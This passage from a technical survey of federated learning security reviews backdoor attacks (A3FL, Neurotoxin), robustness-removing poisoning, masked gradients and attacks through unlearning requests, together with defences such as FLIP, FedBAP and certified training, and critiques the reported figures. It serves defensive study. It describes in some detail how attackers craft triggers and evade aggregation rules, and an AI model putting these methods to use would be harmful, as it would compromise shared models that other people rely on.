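With $h = 0$, the backdoor is half complete after 14 rounds and 95% complete after 59. With $h > 0$, it settles at $0.05/(0.05 + 0.95h)$, which is 84% for $h = 0.01$, 34% for $h = 0.1$ and 10% for $h = 0.5$. Real backdoors don't add up this neatly, but the calculation shows that adversarial training on honest clients has to increase $h$.

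*Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in ordinary training, later honest updates dilute backdoors until they stop working. The Neurotoxin attack slows this dilution by hiding the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change. In 3DFed, the attacker plants a marker in the update and checks the next global model for it to learn whether the backdoor got through. Some attackers also use PGD, applied to the parameters instead of the pixels, to keep their model within a set distance of the global one.

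Dao and colleagues compared one-off and repeated attacks on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. The attackers used a fixed patch as the trigger and added it to 20 of the 64 images in each batch. Norm clipping, in the table below, shrinks any update that exceeds a set size.

| Server rule | Success, one round with scaled updates | Success, repeated attack over 300 rounds |
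|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

Norm clipping and the trimmed mean stop the scaled attack almost completely but do little against the patient one. Krum does the opposite. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum does little against the scaled attack because the malicious updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum favours updates that are close together. Even a server rule that catches most malicious updates may eventually fail, because its small errors accumulate over long training. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* calls this accumulation "backdoor leakage".

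### What honest clients can train against

Honest clients never see the trigger, but they receive the global model, and once it contains the backdoor they can look for traces of the trigger in it. They could do this with ordinary PGD training, because the input changes that most increase a backdoored model's loss may well include a faint copy of the trigger.

The perturbation budget is a bigger obstacle here than in pooled training. Honest clients can close the gap between clean and poisoned images only by perturbing the clean ones. By the earlier rough calculation, a faint blended trigger that a budget of 4/255 could stop in pooled training would therefore need about 8/255 here. A high-contrast patch would be far too large a change for this to work.

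The other approach is to estimate the trigger and train against the estimate. The client looks for a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern $p$ to put there:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p, \qquad \min_{m,\,p}\; L\big(\theta, x', y_t\big) + \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The loss term favours a trigger that makes the model predict the target class $y_t$, and the penalty keeps the mask small. PGD computes a new perturbation for each image and can change every pixel slightly, whereas the estimated trigger can change a few pixels completely and, like a real trigger, must work on a whole set of images with the same pattern.

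### FLIP, step by step

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, built the best-known defence of this kind. Its honest clients do the following:

1. On first being selected, the client takes each class in turn as a possible target and searches for one trigger that sends images of all other classes to it. From the way the loss changes during the search, it estimates how far apart each pair of classes is, and it stores the results. With ten classes this takes ten searches instead of 90.
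2. It picks pairs of classes with a large distance, because these leave the most room for hardening, and estimates a trigger for each pair. If it has more than five images of both classes, it works in both directions, and otherwise only from the class it has.
3. It stamps the estimated triggers on clean images and keeps the true labels.
4. It trains on the stamped and clean images together and sends its parameters to the server, which averages them as usual. Batches hold 64 images and the client adds 64 stamped ones, so the share of adversarial samples is apparently one half.

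When the model is in use, FLIP also rejects any prediction whose confidence is below a threshold, 0.3 for the two simpler datasets and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. A rejected input counts as a failed attack, but the user gets no answer. If the input is a stop sign with a sticker on it, rejection is only a partial success because the sign still goes unrecognised.

A proof for FLIP shows that if the estimated trigger differs from the true one by no more than a certain amount in any pixel, the defence does not reduce the total loss on triggered inputs, and it raises the loss on clean inputs by no more than a bounded amount. The proof assumes one honest client, one malicious client and a model with a single linear layer. The permitted error depends on the true trigger, so a client can't check whether its estimate is close enough.

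Zhang, Tao and colleagues conclude that the attack success rate must fall, but the inequality does not guarantee this. If the defence lowers the model's confidence in the target class from 99% to 90%, the loss rises tenfold but every attack still succeeds. In an experiment that matched the assumptions, on MNIST with an attack in every round, the success rate did fall, from 63.8% to 4.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 80.8%.

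### How much of FLIP's effect comes from training

In their main experiments, Zhang, Tao and colleagues used 100 clients with non-IID data, with ten taking part in each round, and made four of every ten malicious. The attackers began after the model had converged and took part in every round. The researchers also tested each half of the defence alone, which makes this one of the clearer tests of what client training contributes.

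| | No defence | Rejection only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack success | 100.0% | 51.8% | 22.4% | 1.9% |
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 98.7% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack success | 100.0% | 98.5% | 30.7% | 17.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy | 80.4% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, attack success | 84.7% | 83.1% | 52.5% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 77.8% | 72.9% | 75.3% | 71.3% |

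On CIFAR-10, training alone cut the attack's success rate by 32 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time. Rejection alone had almost no effect, yet adding it to training more than halved the remaining success rate. The formula for $b$ suggests why. When four in ten clients are attackers, the backdoor settles at 40% of full strength even if every honest client removes it completely in every round. Training can only weaken such a backdoor, but the threshold then rejects many of the resulting low-confidence predictions. It also rejects low-confidence predictions on clean images, which is probably why clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by seven points.

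The threshold should be chosen with some care. On MNIST, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered attack success only from 1.9% to 0.9% but reduced clean accuracy from 96.6% to 88.9%.

The paper says that every other defence it tested failed against the repeated attack, but in its results Krum held attack success to 0.1% on MNIST and 18.8% on CIFAR-10, lower than FLIP in both cases. On CIFAR-10, though, the model trained with Krum had 40.3% clean accuracy.

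FLIP also depends on a good estimate of the trigger. Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a one-off attack that succeeded 80.5% of the time without a defence. When honest clients trained on randomly chosen patches, it succeeded 81% to 82% of the time. The rate fell to 7.8% with FLIP's estimated triggers and to 2.6% with the true trigger. Random patches thus gave no protection in this test, although patches cut from other images had some effect in pooled training.

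FLIP was also tested against an attacker that knew about the defence. The attacker estimated triggers as the honest clients did and added them to its poisoned data. The attack's success rate stayed at 0.6% on MNIST, 18.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 14.0% on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy dropped to 60.1%. This is a rather weak test, because the attacker was reinforcing the patterns that the honest clients were training against. A better attacker would look for a trigger that survives the training.

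### A3FL, a trigger built to survive forgetting

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, designed that attacker. The malicious client takes the current global model $\theta_t$ and makes a second copy, $\theta'_t$, which it trains to give triggered images their correct labels. The copy stands for the worst that could happen to the backdoor, a defender who knows the exact trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The client then adjusts the trigger $\delta$ so that it works on both models:

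$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta_t, x \oplus \delta, y_t) + \lambda\, L(\theta'_t, x \oplus \delta, y_t)\Big]$$

Here $x \oplus \delta$ is an image with the trigger added, and λ sets the weight of the second model. The client alternates between retraining the copy and improving the trigger. It then adds the trigger to a quarter of its data, trains, and uploads the result.

The experiments used 100 clients, ten per round, and attacks that lasted 100 rounds, so the server would pick a single malicious client about ten times during an attack. With one such client and norm clipping on the server, A3FL succeeded 99.75% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.9% for the best of four rival attacks. Against median aggregation, only A3FL exceeded 80%. It was also hard to notice, because clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 never fell by more than 0.3 points under any of the server rules compared.

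The backdoor also lasted after the attack stopped. With five malicious clients and norm clipping, it still worked more than 80% of the time 1,000 rounds later. Under a rule that reverses the learning rate for parameters on which clients disagree, it still worked 62.4% of the time, while the rival attacks dropped below 50% within 150 rounds.

The copy that learns to forget makes the backdoor last longer, but most of the attack's strength comes from optimising the trigger against the global model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran the attack with and without the copy, using 20 malicious clients and plain averaging. Both versions reached 100% success. After 500 further rounds, success was 97.7% with the copy and 93.4% without it, and after 1,000 it was 84.7% and 69.0%.

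A trigger optimised in this way is partly an evasion attack. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers succeeded up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning. They also found an error in A3FL's published code that let triggered images take pixel values outside the possible range, and they say the attack became significantly weaker when they fixed it. In their benchmark, A3FL still succeeded 96.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, but only 60.1% on handwritten characters. Krum reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 31.9%. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, caught 84.5% of the malicious updates when given the number to expect, but A3FL still succeeded 60.5% of the time.

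### Hardened clients against A3FL

A3FL's original experiments covered 13 server configurations, including plain averaging, but no defence that trains on clients. In *FedBAP*, Yan and colleagues (2025) later tested one such defence, FLIP, against A3FL, alongside their own new defence. They used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with ten clients per round and mildly non-IID data. The figures are average attack success rates over the last 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. BadNets is an ordinary fixed trigger, and LP concentrates the poison in selected layers of the network.

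| Attack | Plain averaging | FLIP | FedBAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.9% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| LP | 91.3% | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| A3FL | 100.0% | 100.0% | 2.4% |

FLIP did better against the two older attacks than in its original tests, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The smaller share of malicious clients, 10% instead of 40%, probably helped. FLIP had no measurable effect against A3FL, and the result was the same with another network and on CIFAR-100.

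The comparison doesn't explain the failure. A3FL prepares its trigger for the kind of training that FLIP does, but it may matter just as much that the attacker keeps adapting the trigger while honest clients work from a model that reflects earlier versions of it. If Yan and colleagues ran the published attack code, its error may also have made A3FL look stronger than it is.

On CIFAR-100, FLIP held the success rate of the BadNets attack to 5.9% on average, but the rate reached 82.5% in at least one of the last 20 rounds. A model deployed from that round would have contained a working backdoor.

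FedBAP differs from FLIP mainly in how strongly it hardens the model. Clients estimate a mask, and the server averages the masks and keeps the pixels that score at least 0.5. Each client then makes its own pattern for those pixels to disturb the network's last hidden layer as much as possible, and trains on images stamped with that pattern but given their true labels. As the model adapts, the loss on these images falls and the training becomes less effective, so the server raises a factor that amplifies the hardening.

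This amplification is essential. Without it, BadNets succeeded 97.3% of the time against FedBAP, about the same as with no defence. Replacing the carefully made pattern with a random one raised the attack's success rate only from 1.6% to 2.3%. FLIP's random patches failed completely, but those had random shapes, so knowing the trigger's location may matter more than knowing its appearance. The need for amplification also fits the formula for $b$. With one attacker in ten clients, honest training that removes 1% of the backdoor per round leaves it at 92% of full strength, while training that removes half leaves it at 18%.

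The right amount of amplification depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know. When 40% of clients ran A3FL, the backdoor came back unless Yan and colleagues tripled the default step by which the amplification factor grows, but quadrupling the step reduced clean accuracy. The server sets the factor from the average of the losses that clients report, so malicious clients could keep it low by reporting high losses, which would make the hardening look effective. FedBAP's clean accuracy was about four points above that of plain averaging (90.0% against 85.8%), but its clients do extra training each round, which may explain the difference.

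### Plain PGD and medical images

Both comparisons support training against an estimated trigger, at least while the trigger stays fixed. Neither includes honest clients that run ordinary PGD, so they don't show whether the federated adversarial training that resists evasion would protect at all against backdoors.

Most work on federated backdoors studies defences other than adversarial training, mainly ones that run on the server. *FAROS* (2026) sorts existing defences into three classes, all of which act on the server. Only one of the 17 defences in BackFed runs on clients.

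*Secure yet fragile* (2026), a study of medical images, reports backdoor success of up to 100% with plain averaging. With FedPer, which personalises part of each client's model, backdoor success was 0% on one set of scans, but the model remained highly vulnerable on another. The study compares federated methods and doesn't vary adversarial training. *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection* (2024) reports that backdoors in a ResNet-18 that classifies skin lesions worked about 98% to 99.6% of the time. The study's defences were norm clipping, a small amount of added noise, and pruning.

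*Fed-Safe* (Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen, 2023) uses adversarial examples in a federation of three clients with images of tumours. The attack success rate it reports is the share of test images whose predicted label changes when someone alters the image. This measures evasion of a finished model, so it can't be compared with the backdoor rates above.

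## Poisoning aimed at the robustness that adversarial training builds

Malicious clients can also attack the robustness that honest clients build through adversarial training. They keep accuracy on clean inputs high but leave the finished model easy to fool with small perturbations. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, since any ordinary evasion attack then works. Robust accuracy after poisoning, or equivalently the evasion success rate, measures the damage. Honest clients can't prevent such an attack just by training harder, so most of the defence depends on how the server combines and checks clients' updates.

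### Three aggregation rules under attack

Zizzo and colleagues ran the first tests in 2020, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 51 clients. They tested each aggregation rule with the maximum number of malicious clients it is designed to tolerate.

The attack on the trimmed mean and Bulyan came from *A Little Is Enough*. For each parameter, the malicious clients all sent the same value, which was below the honest clients' mean by 1.5 standard deviations against the trimmed mean and by one standard deviation against Bulyan. The attack on Krum was a different one, which hides the model's weakness from the usual test.

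| Rule and test | MNIST robust | MNIST clean | Fashion-MNIST robust | Fashion-MNIST clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, no attackers | 92.82% | 99.03% | 69.07% | 85.07% |
| Trimmed mean, 24 attackers | 46.20% | 93.98% | 50.54% | 70.02% |
| Bulyan, no attackers | 92.71% | 99.06% | 69.97% | 88.94% |
| Bulyan, 12 attackers | 79.01% | 96.57% | 60.09% | 78.09% |
| Krum, no attackers | 81.82% | 97.41% | 70.02% | 85.49% |
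| Krum, 24 attackers, standard PGD | 81.99% | 88.42% | 67.41% | 77.33% |
| Krum, 24 attackers, adapted attack | 0.29% | 88.42% | 4.19% | 77.33% |

With the trimmed mean on MNIST, the attack halved robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by only five points. The robust accuracy of 46.20% overstates the model's robustness, because it is the highest value reached during training and robustness dropped quickly afterwards. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy fell by 15 points, which an operator would probably notice.

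The trimmed mean did so badly because the attackers could often set the median. The median of 51 values is the 26th, so if 24 clients send the same low value, that value is the median whenever at least two of the 27 honest clients send something lower. If honest updates are normally distributed, about 7% lie more than 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so an attack value placed at that point becomes the median for just over half of the parameters. The version of the trimmed mean that Zizzo and colleagues used averages the three values nearest the median, which in these cases all come from attackers.

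Zizzo and colleagues conclude that only Bulyan gave meaningful protection. But Bulyan faced 12 attackers, half as many as the trimmed mean did, and they sent less extreme values. The trimmed mean might have done much better against 12 attackers.

### How masked gradients hid the damage

PGD can fail to find adversarial examples because the model is robust or because the gradient gives it no usable direction. In the second case, called gradient masking, the adversarial examples still exist.

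The attack on Krum produced masked gradients through defensive distillation, which works as follows:

1. The malicious client takes the global model and divides its output scores by a "temperature" of 100 before turning them into probabilities. It trains this model on its own data.
2. It relabels the data with the probabilities that the model gives.
3. It trains a second copy of the global model on the new labels, again at a temperature of 100.
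4. It removes the temperature and sends the result to the server.

Suppose two classes' scores differ by 2 after division by 100. The model gives the more likely class a probability of 88%. Without the division, the scores differ by 200, and the less likely class gets a probability of about $10^{-87}$. A 32-bit number can't hold anything that small, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input.

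An attacker who knows about the temperature divides the scores by 100 again, makes adversarial examples with the restored gradient and uses them on the unscaled model. This attack reduced robust accuracy on MNIST from an apparent 81.99% to 0.29%. Adversarial examples made on a different model also exposed the weakness, because they need no gradient from the masked one. They reduced accuracy to 12.64% on MNIST and 33.74% on Fashion-MNIST.

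Distillation worked against Krum because Krum adopts a single client's update in full. The attackers' update still had to stay close to the honest ones, so they retrained only the layer with the fewest weights. The attack failed against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which combine values from different clients for each parameter and so destroy the finely adjusted pattern.

### Robustness unhardening

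Kim and colleagues designed an attack called adversarial robustness unhardening, which removes the robustness. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients that made half of their training samples adversarial. Without the attack, federated adversarial training gave 42.7% robust accuracy and 80.5% clean accuracy. One malicious client then scaled up its update to replace the global model with one from ordinary training. Robust accuracy fell to 0.4% while clean accuracy rose to 85.0%, so an operator who watched only clean accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

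In this first test the attacker already had a non-robust model. A real attacker would have to make one, and Kim and colleagues show how a few clients can make it from the global model. The clients first train among themselves for five rounds on data in which half the images are perturbed, labelling each perturbed image with the wrong class the model predicts for it. They then train for five rounds on clean data alone. The model loses its robustness quickly, even with a single client, but using more clients reduces overfitting and so improves clean accuracy.

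Robust aggregation stopped a single attempt by one client, and robust accuracy stayed at 42.3% with the trimmed mean and 41.6% with the median. Kim and colleagues then let several clients attack over 20 rounds, each time moving the global model part of the way. The third column assumes that the attackers' values are the most extreme on one side. Kim and colleagues proposed the hybrid rule in the last column.

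| Malicious clients, of 40 | Values trimmed at each end | Malicious values left | Robust accuracy, trimmed mean | Robust accuracy, hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 of 36 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 of 32 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 of 32 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 of 24 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83% throughout.

### Why gradual attacks pass

The number of values the server trims is part of the explanation. The single attempt involved one attacker, and the trimmed mean dropped two values at each end. In all four rows of the table, there are more attackers than values dropped at each end, so some malicious values always get through. The trimmed mean's guarantee holds only when there are no more attackers than values dropped at each end. The experiment therefore tests the effect of trimming too few values as well as the effect of patience. In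 practice, a server doesn't know how many attackers there are, and trimming more values also discards more values from honest clients.

The attackers can also send much smaller updates. A lone client among 40 has to multiply its change by 40 to replace the model in one round. Five clients sharing the work need a factor of only 8 each. If they aim to move the model 30% of the way, as in the table's first row, the factor falls to 2.4. If 36 values remain after trimming and three of them are the attackers', the model moves a fifth of the way towards the non-robust one. Ten such rounds would take it 89% of the way if the honest clients' updates didn't change the model. Their training does pull the model back, but evidently too slowly.

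An attacker benefits even from moving the model partway from robust to ordinary, because robustness declines gradually between the two. When Kim and colleagues blended a robust model with an ordinary one, robust accuracy fell steadily as the ordinary model's share grew, while clean accuracy stayed high. The two models are also alike in most layers, which makes the malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones. Label flipping and random noise produce updates that stand out more, and they did less damage to robustness when the server combined updates with the trimmed mean.

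The median resisted the attack much better. Attackers needed more than half of the clients to break it, although smaller groups lowered robustness slightly. But the median can discard the honest clients' adversarial training when only some of them use it, as explained under the share of adversarial samples.

The hybrid rule takes the median in five of the network's 21 layers and the trimmed mean in the rest. Kim and colleagues chose the five layers where robust and ordinary models differ most. When they replaced those layers in a robust model with the ordinary model's, robust accuracy fell from 42.7% to 8.3%. Using the median in those five layers recovered 7 to 12 points under attack, but even the best result was little more than half the original robustness. An attacker who knows which layers use the median might target the others.

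### The privacy objection

Kim and colleagues don't recommend the median for every layer, because the server has to examine each client's update to compute it, and an update can reveal something about the client's data. With plain averaging, the server can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets it learn only the sum of the updates. They regard the trimmed mean as about as private as plain averaging, and the hybrid rule as a compromise.

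That distinction is doubtful, because the server has to sort the clients' values for a parameter to trim the extremes, just as it does to find the median. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which uses the trimmed mean, leaves it to future work to hide individual updates from the server. The hybrid rule therefore protects privacy only if the server can trim values it can't read.

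One such way is to compute on encrypted updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses two or four servers to run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust this way. FLTrust compares clients' updates with one trained on the server's own data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 90% without attackers and fell only slightly when 40% of clients were malicious. Those attacks didn't target robustness, so *PRoVeFL* answers the privacy objection but doesn't show that the rules would stop unhardening. Encryption can't hide everything under Krum, because Krum outputs one client's update.

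Differential privacy raises a separate problem. It adds random noise to the aggregate to hide what any one client contributed, and the noise must be large enough to cover the most that one client could change. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that one client can change the result of robust rules a lot. If every update has length at most $C$, replacing one honest client can move the result of Krum or the median by $2C$, the largest change possible. For a plain average of $n$ clients, the limit is $2C/n$.

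Suppose four honest clients send −1, −1, 1 and 1, and a malicious client sends 1. The median is 1 and the mean is 0.2. If one honest client changes from 1 to −1, the median drops to −1, but the mean drops only to −0.2. With 40 clients, the median could need 40 times as much noise as the mean for the same guarantee.

A compromise may still be worthwhile in practice. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* simulated fraud detection and clinical risk prediction with 20 clients, a quarter of them malicious. Combining the trimmed mean with privacy noise gave about four times the F1 score of plain averaging on the rare class (F1 combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are correct). The trimmed mean did better still without noise, and the trimmed mean's advantage over plain averaging shrank as the noise increased.

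### Honest clients with unusual data

A further objection, which *GuardFed* (2025) raises, is that rules based on similarity break down on non-IID data, where honest updates also look unusual.

One response is to make the honest updates more alike before applying the aggregation rule. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing robust aggregation, includes a method called nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of those closest to it. In the earlier example of uneven adversarial shares, 15 clients sent 1 and 25 sent 0, so the median was 0. If each client's value is first replaced with the average of the 30 values nearest to it, including its own, the first group moves to 0.5 and the second to 0.17. The median is then 0.17, almost half the plain average of 0.375. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) instead proposes that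 the server generate synthetic updates and include them when it takes the median or trimmed mean.

Another defence is to give the server some trusted data for testing the updates directly. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping clients by their loss on such data. The method needs only one honest client besides the server, and it outperformed the median, trimmed mean and Krum against label flipping, reversed updates and random noise.

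Unhardening would be more difficult to detect because it improves clean accuracy. A server that ranked updates by their loss on clean data could well rank malicious updates above honest ones. Testing on PGD adversarial examples would immediately expose a model with 0.4% robust accuracy, but not one with masked gradients.

### Certified federated adversarial training

*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) addresses masked gradients by having the server calculate a region guaranteed to contain every output the model could give for an image under any permitted perturbation. If the correct class has the highest score throughout that region, no permitted perturbation can make the model misclassify the image. The test doesn't search for adversarial examples, so masked gradients don't affect its result.

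The region is a zonotope, a shape that represents how values depend on each other. Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between 0 and 0.5, and a layer computes $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. Considered separately, the outputs range from 0 to 1.5 and from −0.5 to 0.5. But the first is 0 only when both inputs are 0, which makes the second 0 too. A zonotope excludes the impossible combinations, so the calculation gives tighter limits. It still overestimates the range of possible values in later layers, so a model can fail the test on an image whose classification no attack could change.

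The experiments used 500 clients, 175 of them malicious, and selected five at random per round. The server took the median, which tolerates two attackers out of five. Three or more of the selected clients are malicious in about 23% of rounds. The attackers waited for such a round late in training, then submitted either a distilled model or one with a backdoor. The backdoor's trigger was a pattern of faint stripes, smaller than the training budget. The table gives the results on MNIST.

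| Model | Accuracy under PGD, budget 0.25 | Certified accuracy, budget 0.1 | Certified loss, budget 0.1 | Certified loss, budget 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adversarial training | 92.03% | 91.4% | 0.15 | 32.96 |
| Distilled | 95.22% | 0.0% | 8,500 | 44,000 |
| Backdoored | 94.10% | 0.0% | 50.81 | 202.43 |

Under ordinary PGD, both malicious models look slightly more robust than the honest one, but certification clearly separates them from it. Certified loss measures how far a wrong class's score could rise above the correct one's within the region, averaged over the test images. It is needed at the full budget of 0.25 because even the honest model's certified accuracy is zero there. The certificate therefore doesn't prove the robustness the operator wants, but it helps detect when someone replaces the model, because it changes sharply. On CIFAR-10 the backdoored model was less obvious,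 with 41% certified accuracy at a budget of 1/255 against 60% for the honest one.

The server accepts a new model if its clean, robust and certified accuracies are each at least 90% of the previous round's and its certified loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise it skips the round.

Zizzo and colleagues also tried to beat their own defence. Their attacker knew which images the server would certify and trained a distilled model to match the honest statistics on those images. On MNIST, the attack stalled at 500 images after 72 hours of computation, while the server was checking 1,000. Matching the certified loss on more images also made the model actually more robust, which defeats the attacker's purpose. On CIFAR-10, the attack didn't produce a working model. A server that checked only certified accuracy at 0.1 was easier to evade, because the attacker could preserve robustness to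 small perturbations and still remove it at 0.25.

The defence requires the server to have several thousand labelled images of its own, and certification can take a few seconds per image even on the small networks in these experiments. The acceptance rule compares each round only with the last, so a patient attacker could lower robust accuracy by just under 10% each time and more than halve it in seven rounds. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers who join at random can't coordinate over rounds in this way. Given Kim and colleagues' gradual attack, it would be safer to compare each model with an older trusted one as well.

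A server would need this protection less often if there were fewer attackers. If 50 of the 500 clients were malicious instead of 175, they would hold a majority in about one in 120 rounds.

### Lorica with malicious clients

Qi and colleagues designed Lorica's filter to spare honest clients with unusual data by comparing each update with the median of a group of similar updates. The filter discards a client if its update's distance from that median exceeds the group's median distance by more than a set multiple of the typical deviation.

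Suppose the distances in a group of five are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 4.0. The median is 1.2, and the median deviation from it is 0.2. A cutoff three of these deviations above the median is 1.8, so the server drops only the last client. The weakness is that colluding clients can easily dominate a small group, since two of them in a group of three would determine the median themselves.

Only one or two of the 15 clients in the tests were malicious. They either flipped labels or sent updates manipulated to damage the model. Lorica kept higher clean and robust accuracy than its predecessor Sylva combined with the median or the trimmed mean. Its lead grew with the share of attackers, although it was already slightly ahead when every client was honest.

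Neither attack tried to keep clean accuracy high while removing robustness, so the tests don't show how Lorica would fare against unhardening or masked gradients. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that colluding attackers who imitate honest updates may escape the filter. Unhardening updates already resemble honest ones in most layers.

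## Attacks that work through unlearning requests

A client that behaved well throughout training can still attack the model afterwards by asking the server to unlearn some of its data. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, so an operator can't simply refuse these requests. In the one direct test against such an attack, federated adversarial training helped only a little.

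### How a deletion changes someone else's prediction

Suppose a credit model classifies applicants by whether their score is nearer the average for past good borrowers or the average for past bad ones. The good borrowers scored 4, 6 and 8 and the bad ones 0, 1 and 2, so the averages are 6 and 1 and the boundary lies at 3.5. An applicant who scores 3.8 counts as good. If a bank then deletes its record of the borrower who scored 4, the good average rises to 7, the boundary moves to 4, and the same applicant counts as bad. Retraining without the record gives the same result, so the server has made no mistake.

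For a neural network, an attacker can estimate such effects with influence functions. Let $z$ be one of $m$ training examples, $z_t$ the victim's input with its correct label, and $H$ the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The influence of $z$ on the victim is

$$I(z, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The influence $I(z, z_t)$ is the rate at which the victim's loss would change if $z$ counted for more in training. Deleting $z$ reduces its weight by $1/m$, so the victim's loss changes by about $-I(z, z_t)/m$. If the influence is negative, $z$ was lowering the victim's loss, and deleting it raises that loss.

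Plain deletion usually has little effect. With 2,500 training examples and an influence of −50, one deletion adds 0.02 to the loss. Eight such deletions would lower the model's confidence in the right answer from 90% to about 77%, which would not change its prediction. An attacker therefore needs requests that have a larger effect than they appear to.

### FedMUA

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FedMUA*, designed an attack that gets more out of each request by altering the data in it. The attacker knows the victim's features, as a bank might know those of a rival's customer, and proceeds as follows:

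1. It calculates the influence of each of its own training examples on the victim and keeps the most negative ones.
2. Among these, it keeps examples that share a label, because examples from different classes would partly cancel each other out.
3. It changes the features of each example $x_j$ to $x_j - \delta_j$, which lies closer to the victim's input. The size of $\delta_j$ may not exceed a limit ε.
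4. It asks for these altered features to be unlearned, updates its local model to match, and sends the result to the server, which runs its usual unlearning method.

The limit ε is far looser than a perturbation budget in adversarial training. Chen and colleagues set the maximum ε to the full distance between the example and the victim's input, so the altered example can become identical to that input. When they allowed only 60% of that distance, the average success rate fell from 89% to about 73%.

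The FedMUA paper gives two explanations for the effect, and they don't obviously agree. One is that the model unlearns more about the victim than the request appears to cover. The other is that the altered examples end up next to the victim with a different label. If the second is right, the attack works much like dirty-label poisoning aimed at a single point.

The main experiments used two malicious clients, each with a malicious request ratio of 0.3%. If 20 clients split CIFAR-10 equally, that is about eight images per attacker. The server used either FedEraser, with 20 clients, or KNOT, with ten. KNOT groups clients into clusters to limit how much retraining a deletion requires. The Purchase dataset contains shopping records in two classes. The table shows averages over both unlearning methods and four aggregation rules (plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum).

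| Targets misclassified | Purchase | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning without an attack | 7.5% | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| After FedMUA, IID data | 91.2% | 83.7% | 92.5% |
| After FedMUA, non-IID data | 70.0% | 48.7% | 84.0% |

With IID data, the attack succeeded 89% of the time on average, and average accuracy on other inputs changed by less than one percentage point. The aggregation rule made little difference, with success rates between 75% and 95% under all four rules. Which examples the attacker altered mattered much more. When they were chosen at random, the success rate was close to zero on MNIST and about 20% on CIFAR-10.

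The attack weakens as the attacker's share of the federation shrinks. With one malicious client in 20, it succeeded more than 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 10% of the time on MNIST. Attacking nine victims at once instead of one lowered the success rate by about 45%. The attack succeeded 55% of the time on a dataset of real credit records, the dataset closest to the scenario that motivates the paper. Even before the attack, the model classified only about 56% of people in that dataset correctly.

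### The test of federated adversarial training

Chen and colleagues tried federated adversarial training as a defence because the altered examples can count as adversarial data. They varied the share of adversarial samples and averaged the results across three aggregation methods (plain averaging, the median and the trimmed mean). When 90% of the samples were adversarial, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time.

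The discussion of the test gives only this one result and doesn't name the datasets used, so the baseline has to come from the undefended results. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 89% of the time across the three aggregation rules, both unlearning methods and all three datasets. If the test covered the same settings, adversarial training lowered the success rate by about 24 percentage points. That is a small reduction for the computation required, since a 90% share with ten-step PGD takes ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

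The size of the fall is also quite uncertain. The experiments used 40 randomly selected targets, and with separate sets of 40 before and after, a 24-point fall has a margin of error of about 18 points. Each setting may have used even fewer targets, since every success rate in the main results is a multiple of 5%. That pattern fits 20 targets, whereas 40 would also allow values such as 87.5%.

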